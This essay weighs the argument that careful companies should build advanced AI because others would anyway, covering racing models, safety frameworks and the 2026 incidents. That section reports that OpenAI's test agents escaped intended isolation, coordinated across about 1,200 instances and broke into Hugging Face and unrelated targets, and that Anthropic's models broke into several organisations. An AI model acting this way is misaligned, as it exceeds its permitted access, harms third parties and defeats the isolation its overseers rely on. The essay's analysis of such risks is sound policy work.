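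In this example, the careful company would cut the risk by two-fifths if it led, but its entry cuts the expected risk by a tenth at best, because it probably won't lead. Its entry also speeds up the race, which does harm whether or not it leads. A company with a small chance of leading therefore has a weak case for entering, however careful it is.

Founders are also poor judges of *p*. In early 2018 Musk wanted to make OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that this was the only path with any hope against Google, and that even then the chance of being a counterweight was small but not zero. If he had meant 2%, the gain in the example would have been 0.16 points, which even slightly faster racing would outweigh. OpenAI did not become part of Tesla, and it was ahead of Google within five years.

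The formula leaves out any good a careful company does without leading, such as publishing safety research or raising its competitors' standards. These effects could justify entering the field even when *p* is low.

### Whether someone else would build it

The formula also assumes that the first premise is true. If there were only a 60% chance that anyone else would build advanced AI, the risk without the careful company would be 60% of 20%, or 12%, which is the same risk the careful company would create by building it. Entry would then not reduce the risk, even if it did not speed up anyone else. In this example, a founder has to be more than 60% sure that others will build advanced AI before entry can help.

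Amodei has argued that powerful AI was probably inevitable once humanity invented the transistor, because it needs little more than the right combination of data and computing power. The argument is hard to dispute when applied to any one company in 2026, because several companies are at the frontier and the exit of one would not stop the others.

Anthropic's history supports this argument. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so holding Claude back delayed public chatbots by a few months at most.

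Countries have restrained other technologies, though:

- The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had already given up its own offensive programme. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly ran an enormous one.
- In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They continued testing underground.
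- In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments in genetic engineering until they had agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California.
- Many countries banned human reproductive cloning after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, and nobody is known to have cloned a person.

These examples refute the claim that people always build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence about AI, because giving up these technologies required little sacrifice. Generals who gave up anthrax still had nuclear weapons, and there was never a large market for cloned people. Amodei thinks AI could earn trillions of dollars a year. Violations of a ban on advanced AI would also be harder to detect, since seismometers can pick up a nuclear test on another continent but a training run looks much like other work in a data centre.

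Delaying a technology can also be worthwhile even if nobody can prevent it forever. Altman asked in 2015 whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, but we can infer little from his answer about whether development could be delayed by 20 years. If safety researchers would use the extra time well, a founder who speeds up the technology does harm even if it was always going to arrive.

Critics also say that the belief that others will build AI anyway is self-fulfilling. A founder who holds it starts a company, and the next founder can then point to that company as proof. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded partly because of this belief, and their existence now makes it much easier to defend. Musk, for example, started xAI in 2023 after saying that a pause was unrealistic.

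Amodei himself makes this kind of criticism of people who think doom is inevitable. Yet he called a substantial slowdown untenable only eight months before he proposed one. Other things had changed by then, but such predictions affect what is possible, because legislators have little reason to attempt a slowdown if the people who run the leading companies say it is impossible.

The charge is less convincing against someone without that influence. If ten companies are racing because each expects the others to race, an eleventh founder cannot stop them by believing something else. Even if he is right that the race will continue, he may be wrong to join it, because whether he should join depends on the argument's other premises.

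### Whether the new company would be more careful

The second and third premises concern *r* − *c*, the difference that a careful leader would make. Its size depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic described three scenarios, which give very different results in the formula:

| Scenario | Difficulty of making AI safe | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely sufficient | *r* is already low, so a careful leader gains little |
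| Intermediate | Hard, but possible with enough focused work | *r* − *c* can be large, so entry may help |
| Pessimistic | Essentially impossible | *c* is about as high as *r*, so entry gains nothing |

The argument that someone else will build advanced AI anyway is strongest for people who, like Amodei, think safety is hard but achievable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, no matter who builds it, so they see no benefit in having a careful developer in the lead. An optimist such as Yann LeCun doesn't need the argument, because he can support building AI for its benefits alone.

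A company may not know which scenario it is in. Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios could look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. In a pessimistic scenario, it planned to collect evidence and warn others so that they could help prevent dangerous development. This would help only if Anthropic recognised the danger in time and other companies believed its warning. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

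Even if care makes a large difference, the founder has to be right that his company would be the careful one. Nearly every founder has thought so, and the companies have long distrusted one another. Musk hoped OpenAI would counter Google's dominance in AI, according to Fortune (2023). By his account, he had fallen out with Google co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital minds.

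Within two years OpenAI's founders distrusted each other. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk in 2017 that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They noted Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create such a dictatorship, and objected that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI would let Musk himself become a dictator. They also told Altman that they had been unable to fully trust his judgement and did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him.

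Musk, Amodei and Sutskever all founded competitors to OpenAI after leaving it. Musk left the board in 2018. Amodei left because he feared that OpenAI did not take the dangers seriously enough, according to Lawfare. Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive in 2023 and left the following year.

In theory, these founders could all have been right. OpenAI could have been more careful than Google, and Anthropic more careful than OpenAI. But the companies they distrusted stayed in the race, so each new company added a competitor. It also takes time to find out how careful a company is. In 2015 an outsider would have struggled to explain why OpenAI would be safer than DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg already considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Eleven years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That doesn't prove Google would have done better without competitors,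 but Altman had meant OpenAI to be the safer company.

Anthropic has better evidence for its claim than OpenAI had in 2015, because it now has a record of costly delays and refusals. But founders deciding whether to start a company have no such record, and can rely only on their opinion of themselves and their colleagues.

### Whether entry speeds up the race

Anthropic acknowledged the fourth premise as early as 2023, when it wrote that it had to keep safety research from hastening the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave safety researchers with outdated models. It withheld research that would mainly make AI more capable, and waited to release Claude until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

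In 2026 Claude is one of the best public models. Amodei admits a "real tension" in this position. He writes that a leading company has more influence over the others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". So the success that makes *p* large tends to make *a* large too.

A new leader accelerates the field partly by frightening its competitors. Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release and announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February. Competitors also learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider keeps pace with less effort because the leader blocks the wind. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models (called distillation), adopt methods that Americans have already proven, and pick up ideas from blog posts and parties. ChinaTalk estimates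 that they are six or seven months behind American companies and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help.

A defender of Anthropic can answer that one company adds little to this pressure, because the leading American companies are so close together. If the leader dropped out, the next company would reach the same point a few months later, so the leader has shortened everyone else's time to prepare by only those few months. That estimate is reasonable for one generation of models, but it is too low if the pressure also makes every other company invest more and test less, year after year.

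A leader can also slow down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. But slowing down reduces the lead that makes the company's caution matter. Suppose that moving more slowly cuts *c* in the earlier example from 12% to 8%, but also cuts *p* from 0.25 to 0.15. The gain falls from 2 points to 1.8, so the company's entry does slightly less good even though the company has become much safer. Someone who accepts the counterfactual argument therefore has a reason not to slow down much alone, and to ask for rules that slow everyone.

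### Authoritarian rivals

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers. This makes the second premise more important, because a government that already spies on and imprisons its critics could use powerful AI to rule permanently.

But the China argument supports keeping a country ahead more than it supports any particular company. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI or Google would probably be leading today, and both are American. Anthropic's *r* should therefore be the risk under OpenAI or Google, not the risk under the Chinese government. Another American company helps the democracies against China only if it widens their lead, which is hard when Chinese companies are so close behind. The China argument is much stronger against a proposal to stop every American company at once.

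*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), argues that even a country that cares only about itself should not race, which means developing AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. Supporters of racing believe the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to dominate the world. On this view, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

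Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score each outcome and then revise the scores in two steps. Only the order of the scores matters.

| What the two countries do | Supporters' view | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 3, other 0 |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

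They lower the score for a mutual race because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and solving alignment would prevent only one of them. A country that feared losing might start a war to stop its rival from finishing. AI could help find an enemy's nuclear submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting. A race also doesn't leave enough time for laws and treaties. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

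They lower the score for racing alone because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Its lead might be too small, and a rival could keep it small by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre. The usual answer is that recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a huge one. They reply that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and a country that lost control of its AI would have no advantage over anyone.

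On the final scores, racing and holding back are equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is better, by 1 to 0, against a rival that races. A government that took these scores literally and didn't know what its rival would do would therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid this conclusion by denying that the rival's choice is fixed. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think that certainty is unrealistic, because a country that races convinces its rival that it must race too, while one that holds back can use agreements, inspections and sanctions to make racing less attractive.

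In 2025 they also argued that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers let anyone download many of the leading models. The last point is weaker now, since all eight of the November 2026 releases described earlier were closed.

In January, Amodei wrote that he did not see how anyone could convince authoritarian countries to stop developing AI, given its economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce a promise they made. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the Cold War superpowers managed to cooperate, but do not estimate how likely a similar agreement on AI is. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. A hotline does not slow AI development, but the agreement is some evidence that the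 two governments can cooperate on AI.

Amodei's plan to deny authoritarian countries advanced chips is a compromise between racing to build AI and stopping. Until those countries learn to make their own, democracies could use the extra time to build AI more carefully. The plan doesn't depend on trusting China, but it could persuade China that the United States is trying to dominate it.

ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that slowing down might reduce the American lead over China less than Amodei feared in January. If American companies held back new models for six extra months of testing, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy, and the lead might stay the same or even grow. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. These are one analyst's projections, and they would be wrong if Chinese companies could make the same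 advances on their own.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginally better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, engineers and allies also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Proponents of the counterfactual argument can answer this second question only if the democracies use their lead to make AI safer. If they use it only to stay ahead, *c* is hardly lower than *r* for loss of control.

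### The ethics of doing what someone else would do

Suppose that all four premises are true. Some philosophers would still doubt that this makes it right to build.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, a chemist in poor health with small children and no job. An older colleague can get him work in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons and wants to refuse. The colleague tells him that the job will then go to another chemist, who has no such scruples and will pursue the research more zealously.

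If only consequences matter, George should obviously take the job, since his family would have an income and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought this was probably the wrong answer and certainly not an obvious one. In his view, people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, beyond any they have for what others do after they refuse. He argued that requiring George to give up his deepest convictions whenever this would lead to a better outcome attacks his integrity, because it treats his own actions as just another way to produce results.

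A careful AI company resembles George, except that George would do good by working slowly, whereas the company has to keep up with the frontier to have any influence. Its founders must therefore pursue the work as zealously as their rivals and hope that their safeguards outweigh the harm.

The stakes are also much higher than in George's case. If staying out raised the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, that would mean about 80 million more deaths on average, and refusing to protect one's own integrity could look self-indulgent. Williams did not think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion example, a captain is about to shoot 20 captives but offers to free the other 19 if a visitor named Jim kills one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably accept. But Jim can see the captives and hear the offer, while an AI founder has only rough guesses about *p*,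 *r*, *c* and *a*, and a personal interest in what those values are.

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examined a related excuse. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. Their consciences trouble them, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice what any one bandit took, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that people should count their share of a harm even when it is too small to notice.

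This is a good answer to a founder who says his company adds very little to the race. Suppose four companies enter, each with a 25% chance of leading. Each expects to reduce the risk by 2 points by being more careful and to add 1 point by speeding up the race, so each enters expecting to lower the risk by 1 point. If only one of them is really more careful, the four together reduce the risk by 2 points and add 4, a net increase of 2 points.

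The bandit example is a weaker answer to a founder who says that someone would take his place. If another bandit would eat any bean that one bandit leaves, leaving it does not save any food for the victims. Employees at AI companies can often truthfully say that someone would replace them, since many qualified people want their jobs, but founders usually cannot. OpenAI did not leave the race when Anthropic entered it, and there is no particular reason to think that another company would have appeared if Anthropic had stayed out.

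The last problem is the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several well-intentioned people can each take an action that affects everyone, and one of them is enough to make it happen. Whether the action happens then depends on whoever judges it most favourably, who may be the person who has overestimated its value the most.

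For example, suppose that five laboratories could each start a race to superintelligence, and that starting it would be a mistake. Each laboratory has an 80% chance of judging this correctly, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so there is about a 67% chance that at least one starts the race. With ten laboratories, that chance rises to about 89%.

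People who decided that founding an AI company would make things worse did not found one, so those who did are disproportionately people who overestimated their own care or underestimated how much they would speed up the race. A founder persuaded by the argument that someone else will build advanced AI anyway should therefore trust his estimates less, particularly if equally informed people with the same aims have chosen not to start a company.

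The curse applies less directly once a race has begun. If one laboratory has already made the mistake, the others can no longer prevent it by holding back, and a careful one might reduce the damage by joining. But each laboratory can still misjudge whether to build systems more advanced than any that exist.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should often defer to the group, for instance by acting only if most members would agree. This rule might not have stopped the AI companies, since only about a third of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey favoured slower development.

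## The argument that a careful company can raise the industry's standards

Anthropic claims two benefits that the entry formula leaves out. One is safety research on the most capable models, which a company can do only if it has such models. The other is what Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a careful and successful company pushes its competitors to become safer.

### Whether safety research needs the most capable models

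In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic justified working at the frontier partly by arguing that some problems and some safety methods can be studied only on large models. It also argued that researchers need a series of models of increasing size to learn how each method changes as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of the danger.

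Anthropic concluded that it had to develop its own models rather than just pay for access to another company's. A customer can send questions and read the answers, but usually cannot inspect the model's internal calculations or retrain it freely.

Constitutional AI is a line of research that needed a large model. Anthropic's researchers write a list of principles, ask the model to criticise its own answers against them, and have it rewrite those answers. They train the model on the improved answers, and then on its own judgements of which of two answers follows the principles better. This replaces much of human raters' work. A small model cannot apply the principles well enough to find its own mistakes.

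Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what calculations a model performs internally, made its first progress without frontier models. Some of Anthropic's staff had found understandable components in image-recognition models before the company existed. They then extended the approach to small language models and found a mechanism that seemed to explain much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Anthropic hopes that researchers will eventually review models much as programmers review code, and catch any that are only pretending to behave well. Researchers will eventually have to test that on large models, but they could develop the basic methods on small ones. Anthropic also studies traits such as deception by training them into models too weak to do harm.

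The value of the research depends on which of Anthropic's three scenarios is true. In the optimistic one, the research would mostly speed up useful applications, and the company might turn to problems such as shifts in international power. In the intermediate one, Anthropic would find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them to other developers. It also described a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the world might halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety. Because signs of a pessimistic scenario could be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic said it should always assume it might be in one until it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

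This plan leaves out how much risk Anthropic would accept while it was finding out. Suppose its researchers think safety is hard but achievable, and put the chance that their next model causes a catastrophe at 1%. That fits the intermediate scenario, in which the plan is to keep working on the problem. But no regulator would license a nuclear reactor with a 1% chance of killing millions of people, so there is a good case for stopping in much of the intermediate scenario.

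Critics also object that safety research makes AI more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Shane Legg, Amodei and others developed its modern form in 2017, several of them out of concern for safety. OpenAI later used RLHF to build ChatGPT from a program that continued text, and ChatGPT started the commercial race.

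Anthropic maintains that RLHF was real safety research because it made models more honest and more useful as assistants in further safety work, and because Constitutional AI could not have existed without it. Anthropic also argues that safety methods with commercial value encourage other developers to invest in them. Even if all of this is true, RLHF may have taken more time from safety researchers than it saved them. Anthropic withholds most of its capability research to limit this problem. But several of its founders had already worked out the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI.

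The idea that some dangers appear only in the most capable models is also an argument against building them. If such dangers can appear suddenly, each stronger model may be dangerous in a way nobody foresaw. A researcher who expects this has reason to study existing models before training the next one.

Amodei himself thinks today's models give researchers plenty to study, so the research argument for training stronger ones was better in 2023, when models were much weaker. Anthropic can reply that if it stopped while its competitors continued, it would soon be studying obsolete models. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that someone else will build advanced AI anyway.

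### How a race to the top would work

Amodei does not mean that a careful company should rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He means that it can show by example that responsible practices are possible, and that competitors will then adopt them out of self-interest. The influence could travel in four ways:

- **Recruits.** Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them. He says that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.
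- **Customers.** A bank that receives a detailed safety report from Anthropic can ask OpenAI for one too. Amodei says that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect as recruits.
- **Published methods.** A competitor can copy a safety method more cheaply than it could invent one.
- **Regulation.** A company can hardly tell legislators that a rule is impossible to follow if a competitor already follows it. Published analyses of risk also help the public and legislators to know what to ask for.

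Amodei does not say which practices spread through recruits, so his account is hard to check. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but suspects it can mislead competitors. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company is proud of, so competitors may overestimate how much recruits care about it. That mistake would still do some good if it made the competitors safer.

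Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher who designs software for learning, criticized *Core views* in April 2023, soon after it came out. He found nothing in it about how Anthropic would affect other laboratories, or why they would pay attention to its safety research. He also found nothing about the incentives of the company's founders, funders and employees, all of whom stood to gain from going faster, and he asked why anyone should trust the company. He quoted Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka feared that without trust in its leaders, Anthropic was only "adding another player to an AI arms race".

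Amodei's later account answers the question about other laboratories, since recruits and customers can influence a competitor that has no particular interest in safety. On the question of trust, it only points to Anthropic's record. Matuschak also complained that *Core views* ignored people who use AI to do harm, which was slightly unfair because it does mention misuse, though only in passing.

Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field, and adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz uses both points against him. He thinks Anthropic is racing towards both superintelligence and higher standards, and drawing its competitors into both races. If it could raise standards from second place, it has less reason to lead. And because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, he doubts that raising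 standards this way is worth speeding up the field.

Anthropic could answer that imperfect standards are better than none, and that a company far behind the frontier would lose the recruits and customers who give it influence. Both points are plausible, but they do not show how close to the frontier such a company needs to be. A company six months behind the leader might have nearly as much influence on standards and do much less to speed up the race.

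### The race to the bottom

A race to the bottom is the opposite process, in which each company takes fewer precautions because its competitors do. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this process, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

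A team's payoff depends on what happens:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Its own AI succeeds | 1 |
| Another team's AI succeeds | 1 − *e* |
| The winning AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The number *e* measures enmity between the teams. At 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

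Suppose two teams do not know how capable either of them is, and *μ* and *e* both equal 1. If both start with complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team then lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so the team gains about 0.01. It also adds a 1% chance of disaster whenever it wins, which is about half the time, so it loses about 0.005. Lowering its safety therefore leaves the team about 0.005 better off on average.

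The other team makes the same calculation, and both keep cutting. Winning becomes less valuable as they do, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At a safety level of 0.5, cutting another 0.01 gains a team 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, and loses it the same amount. So both teams stop there, with a 50% chance of disaster. Each team has a 50% chance of winning, the same as when both were completely safe.

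For *n* teams that know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium is

*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
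|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because each team is less likely to win and suffer the consequences of its own carelessness, so it has less reason to be careful. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

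Less hostility between teams reduces the risk, because teams that could accept a rival's success have less reason to take risks. In the two-team example, halving hostility removes the risk if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues suggest teams could reduce hostility by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging.

Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that learns it is behind has to take more risks to win, and a leader that learns a rival is close cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. This is a problem for a race to the top, which relies on companies publishing what their models can do.

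But the result may not apply to real companies. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. If luck matters more, public knowledge is often safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less fiercely. They also considered what happens if a losing team's AI can cause a disaster too. The race then becomes more dangerous, because teams that have fallen behind take the fewest precautions, and every team can rely on the others to be careful.

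According to the "race to the top" argument, safety work can slow a company down, but it can also help the company win if it attracts researchers and customers. Publishing the methods then makes it easier for every company to reach a given level of safety.

The two-team example shows roughly how large these effects must be. Adding a third team lowers *s* from one half to one third and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. To bring that chance back to 50%, the newcomer would have to cut the competitive disadvantage of safety by a third for all three teams. A sixth team joining five others would have to cut it by only a sixth. A careful company therefore needs less influence to justify entering a crowded field than to justify becoming the third competitor, provided that its influence reaches every team.

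The risk of exposure could also give companies a reason to be careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams that share a market in proportion to their speed, but the public may find out that a team ignored safety and refuse to use its product. A careless team that moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival takes 60% of the market instead of 50%, so it gains from carelessness unless the chance of exposure is more than one in six. This calculation leaves out whatever the team saves by skipping precautions. Frontier companies may face a higher chance of exposure than that, but the penalty is much milder than in the model. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face became public within days, and OpenAI launched a new flagship model four months later.

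In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a similar position. Paired players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

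Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 players and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also found weaker evidence that players were more likely to choose it when they were behind.

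The researchers found these patterns after their predictions failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The game is also only loosely like an AI race, because its penalty fell only on the player who took the risk, while the race endangers everyone. If companies behave like these players, a careful one could make its competitors more careful by example. But if it took the lead, its competitors would all be behind, and players who were behind seem to have taken more risks.

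### Standards that leave the speed alone

A race to the top could spread good safety practices without slowing anyone down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much slowing down would reduce the risk. He modelled the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed one rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%.

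Gan also tested raising safety standards without other changes. Making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, reduced the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. When one laboratory slowed down by itself, its rivals slowed down less than it did, so the industry got only part of the benefit of a common rule.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as illustrations. A different starting risk would make the gap between racing and coordinating smaller or larger. His reasoning is more useful than the numbers. He argues that each laboratory gets the full reward for arriving first but bears only part of the danger it adds, and that better safety practices do not change this.

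One of Gan's results also goes against Anthropic's policy of withholding capability research. In his model, if every laboratory published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan acknowledges that real publication involves delays and would also help foreign rivals, which is a serious objection for a company worried about authoritarian states.

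Such states might also be less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those who neglect safety may reach superintelligence first, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. Recruits and customers would have little influence on such a government.

### Safety frameworks and the pledge to pause

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. A safety framework lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them, and the safeguards each would require. For example, a company might promise to add stronger filters and better protection against theft before releasing a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

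*Core views* had said that Anthropic planned commitments of this kind, and the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Meta and xAI each released a framework or a draft of one in early 2025. Later that year, California's SB 53 required the largest developers to publish a framework.

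As Amodei's theory predicts, one company acted, its competitors followed, and a legislature then made the practice compulsory. But METR had also promoted the idea, and the British government asked companies for their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. Anthropic probably led companies to publish frameworks earlier and in more detail, but they might well have published similar documents without it.

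In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, the most demanding part of its policy, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

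This change can reasonably be defended, because a company that pauses while its rivals are close behind loses the lead to them, and Gan's model suggests that a pause by one company achieves much less than a rule for all. But the condition releases Anthropic from its promise when the race is closest, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect companies to skimp most on safety. It also weakens Anthropic's claim to set an example, since a competitor can now say that even the most careful company will not stop alone. Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed a training run, though it had not promised to.

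Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Not all of them were following Anthropic, since OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That clause allows a small race to the bottom, although OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed.

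### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which had been taking a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Amodei wrote that the attackers had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the group's success.

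At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations, first in April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry. He warned against dismissing the attack on Hugging Face as one company's failure, and said every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

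These incidents show a gap in the early safety frameworks. The frameworks focused on what a company must do before it releases a model, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks years earlier and employed large safety teams, so the spread of these frameworks did not ensure good practice.

The companies' response was more encouraging. OpenAI published a technical report and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish their own findings. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins within two weeks of OpenAI's discovery. The companies may have been matching each other's openness, as would be expected in a race to the top, but they may also have expected the victims to speak first, as Hugging Face had done.

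### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators in the company with access similar to its employees'. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. This would cover some of what the earlier frameworks missed. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

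Altman promised within days that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Amodei says the accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. In 17 days, one company's commitment had spread to its main competitors, at least on paper.

This is the quickest apparent success of the race to the top, but OpenAI had other reasons to agree. Its agents had attacked another company two months earlier, and outside supervision was an obvious way to regain trust, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example added. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

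Mowshowitz called the commitment excellent, but reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised. Both have trade secrets to protect, and full access turned out to be expensive and inconvenient. He also worries about risk reports, because Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 but treats a separate one as its real policy. A less scrupulous company could easily satisfy the law with paperwork.

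Anthropic can reply that evaluators with partial access still learn more than outsiders with none, and that it had begun working with evaluators by November. That is a fair answer for the first few months, but it will be less convincing if the restrictions stay, because a company that controls what its evaluators see can hide whatever is most embarrassing.

### Grades from outside

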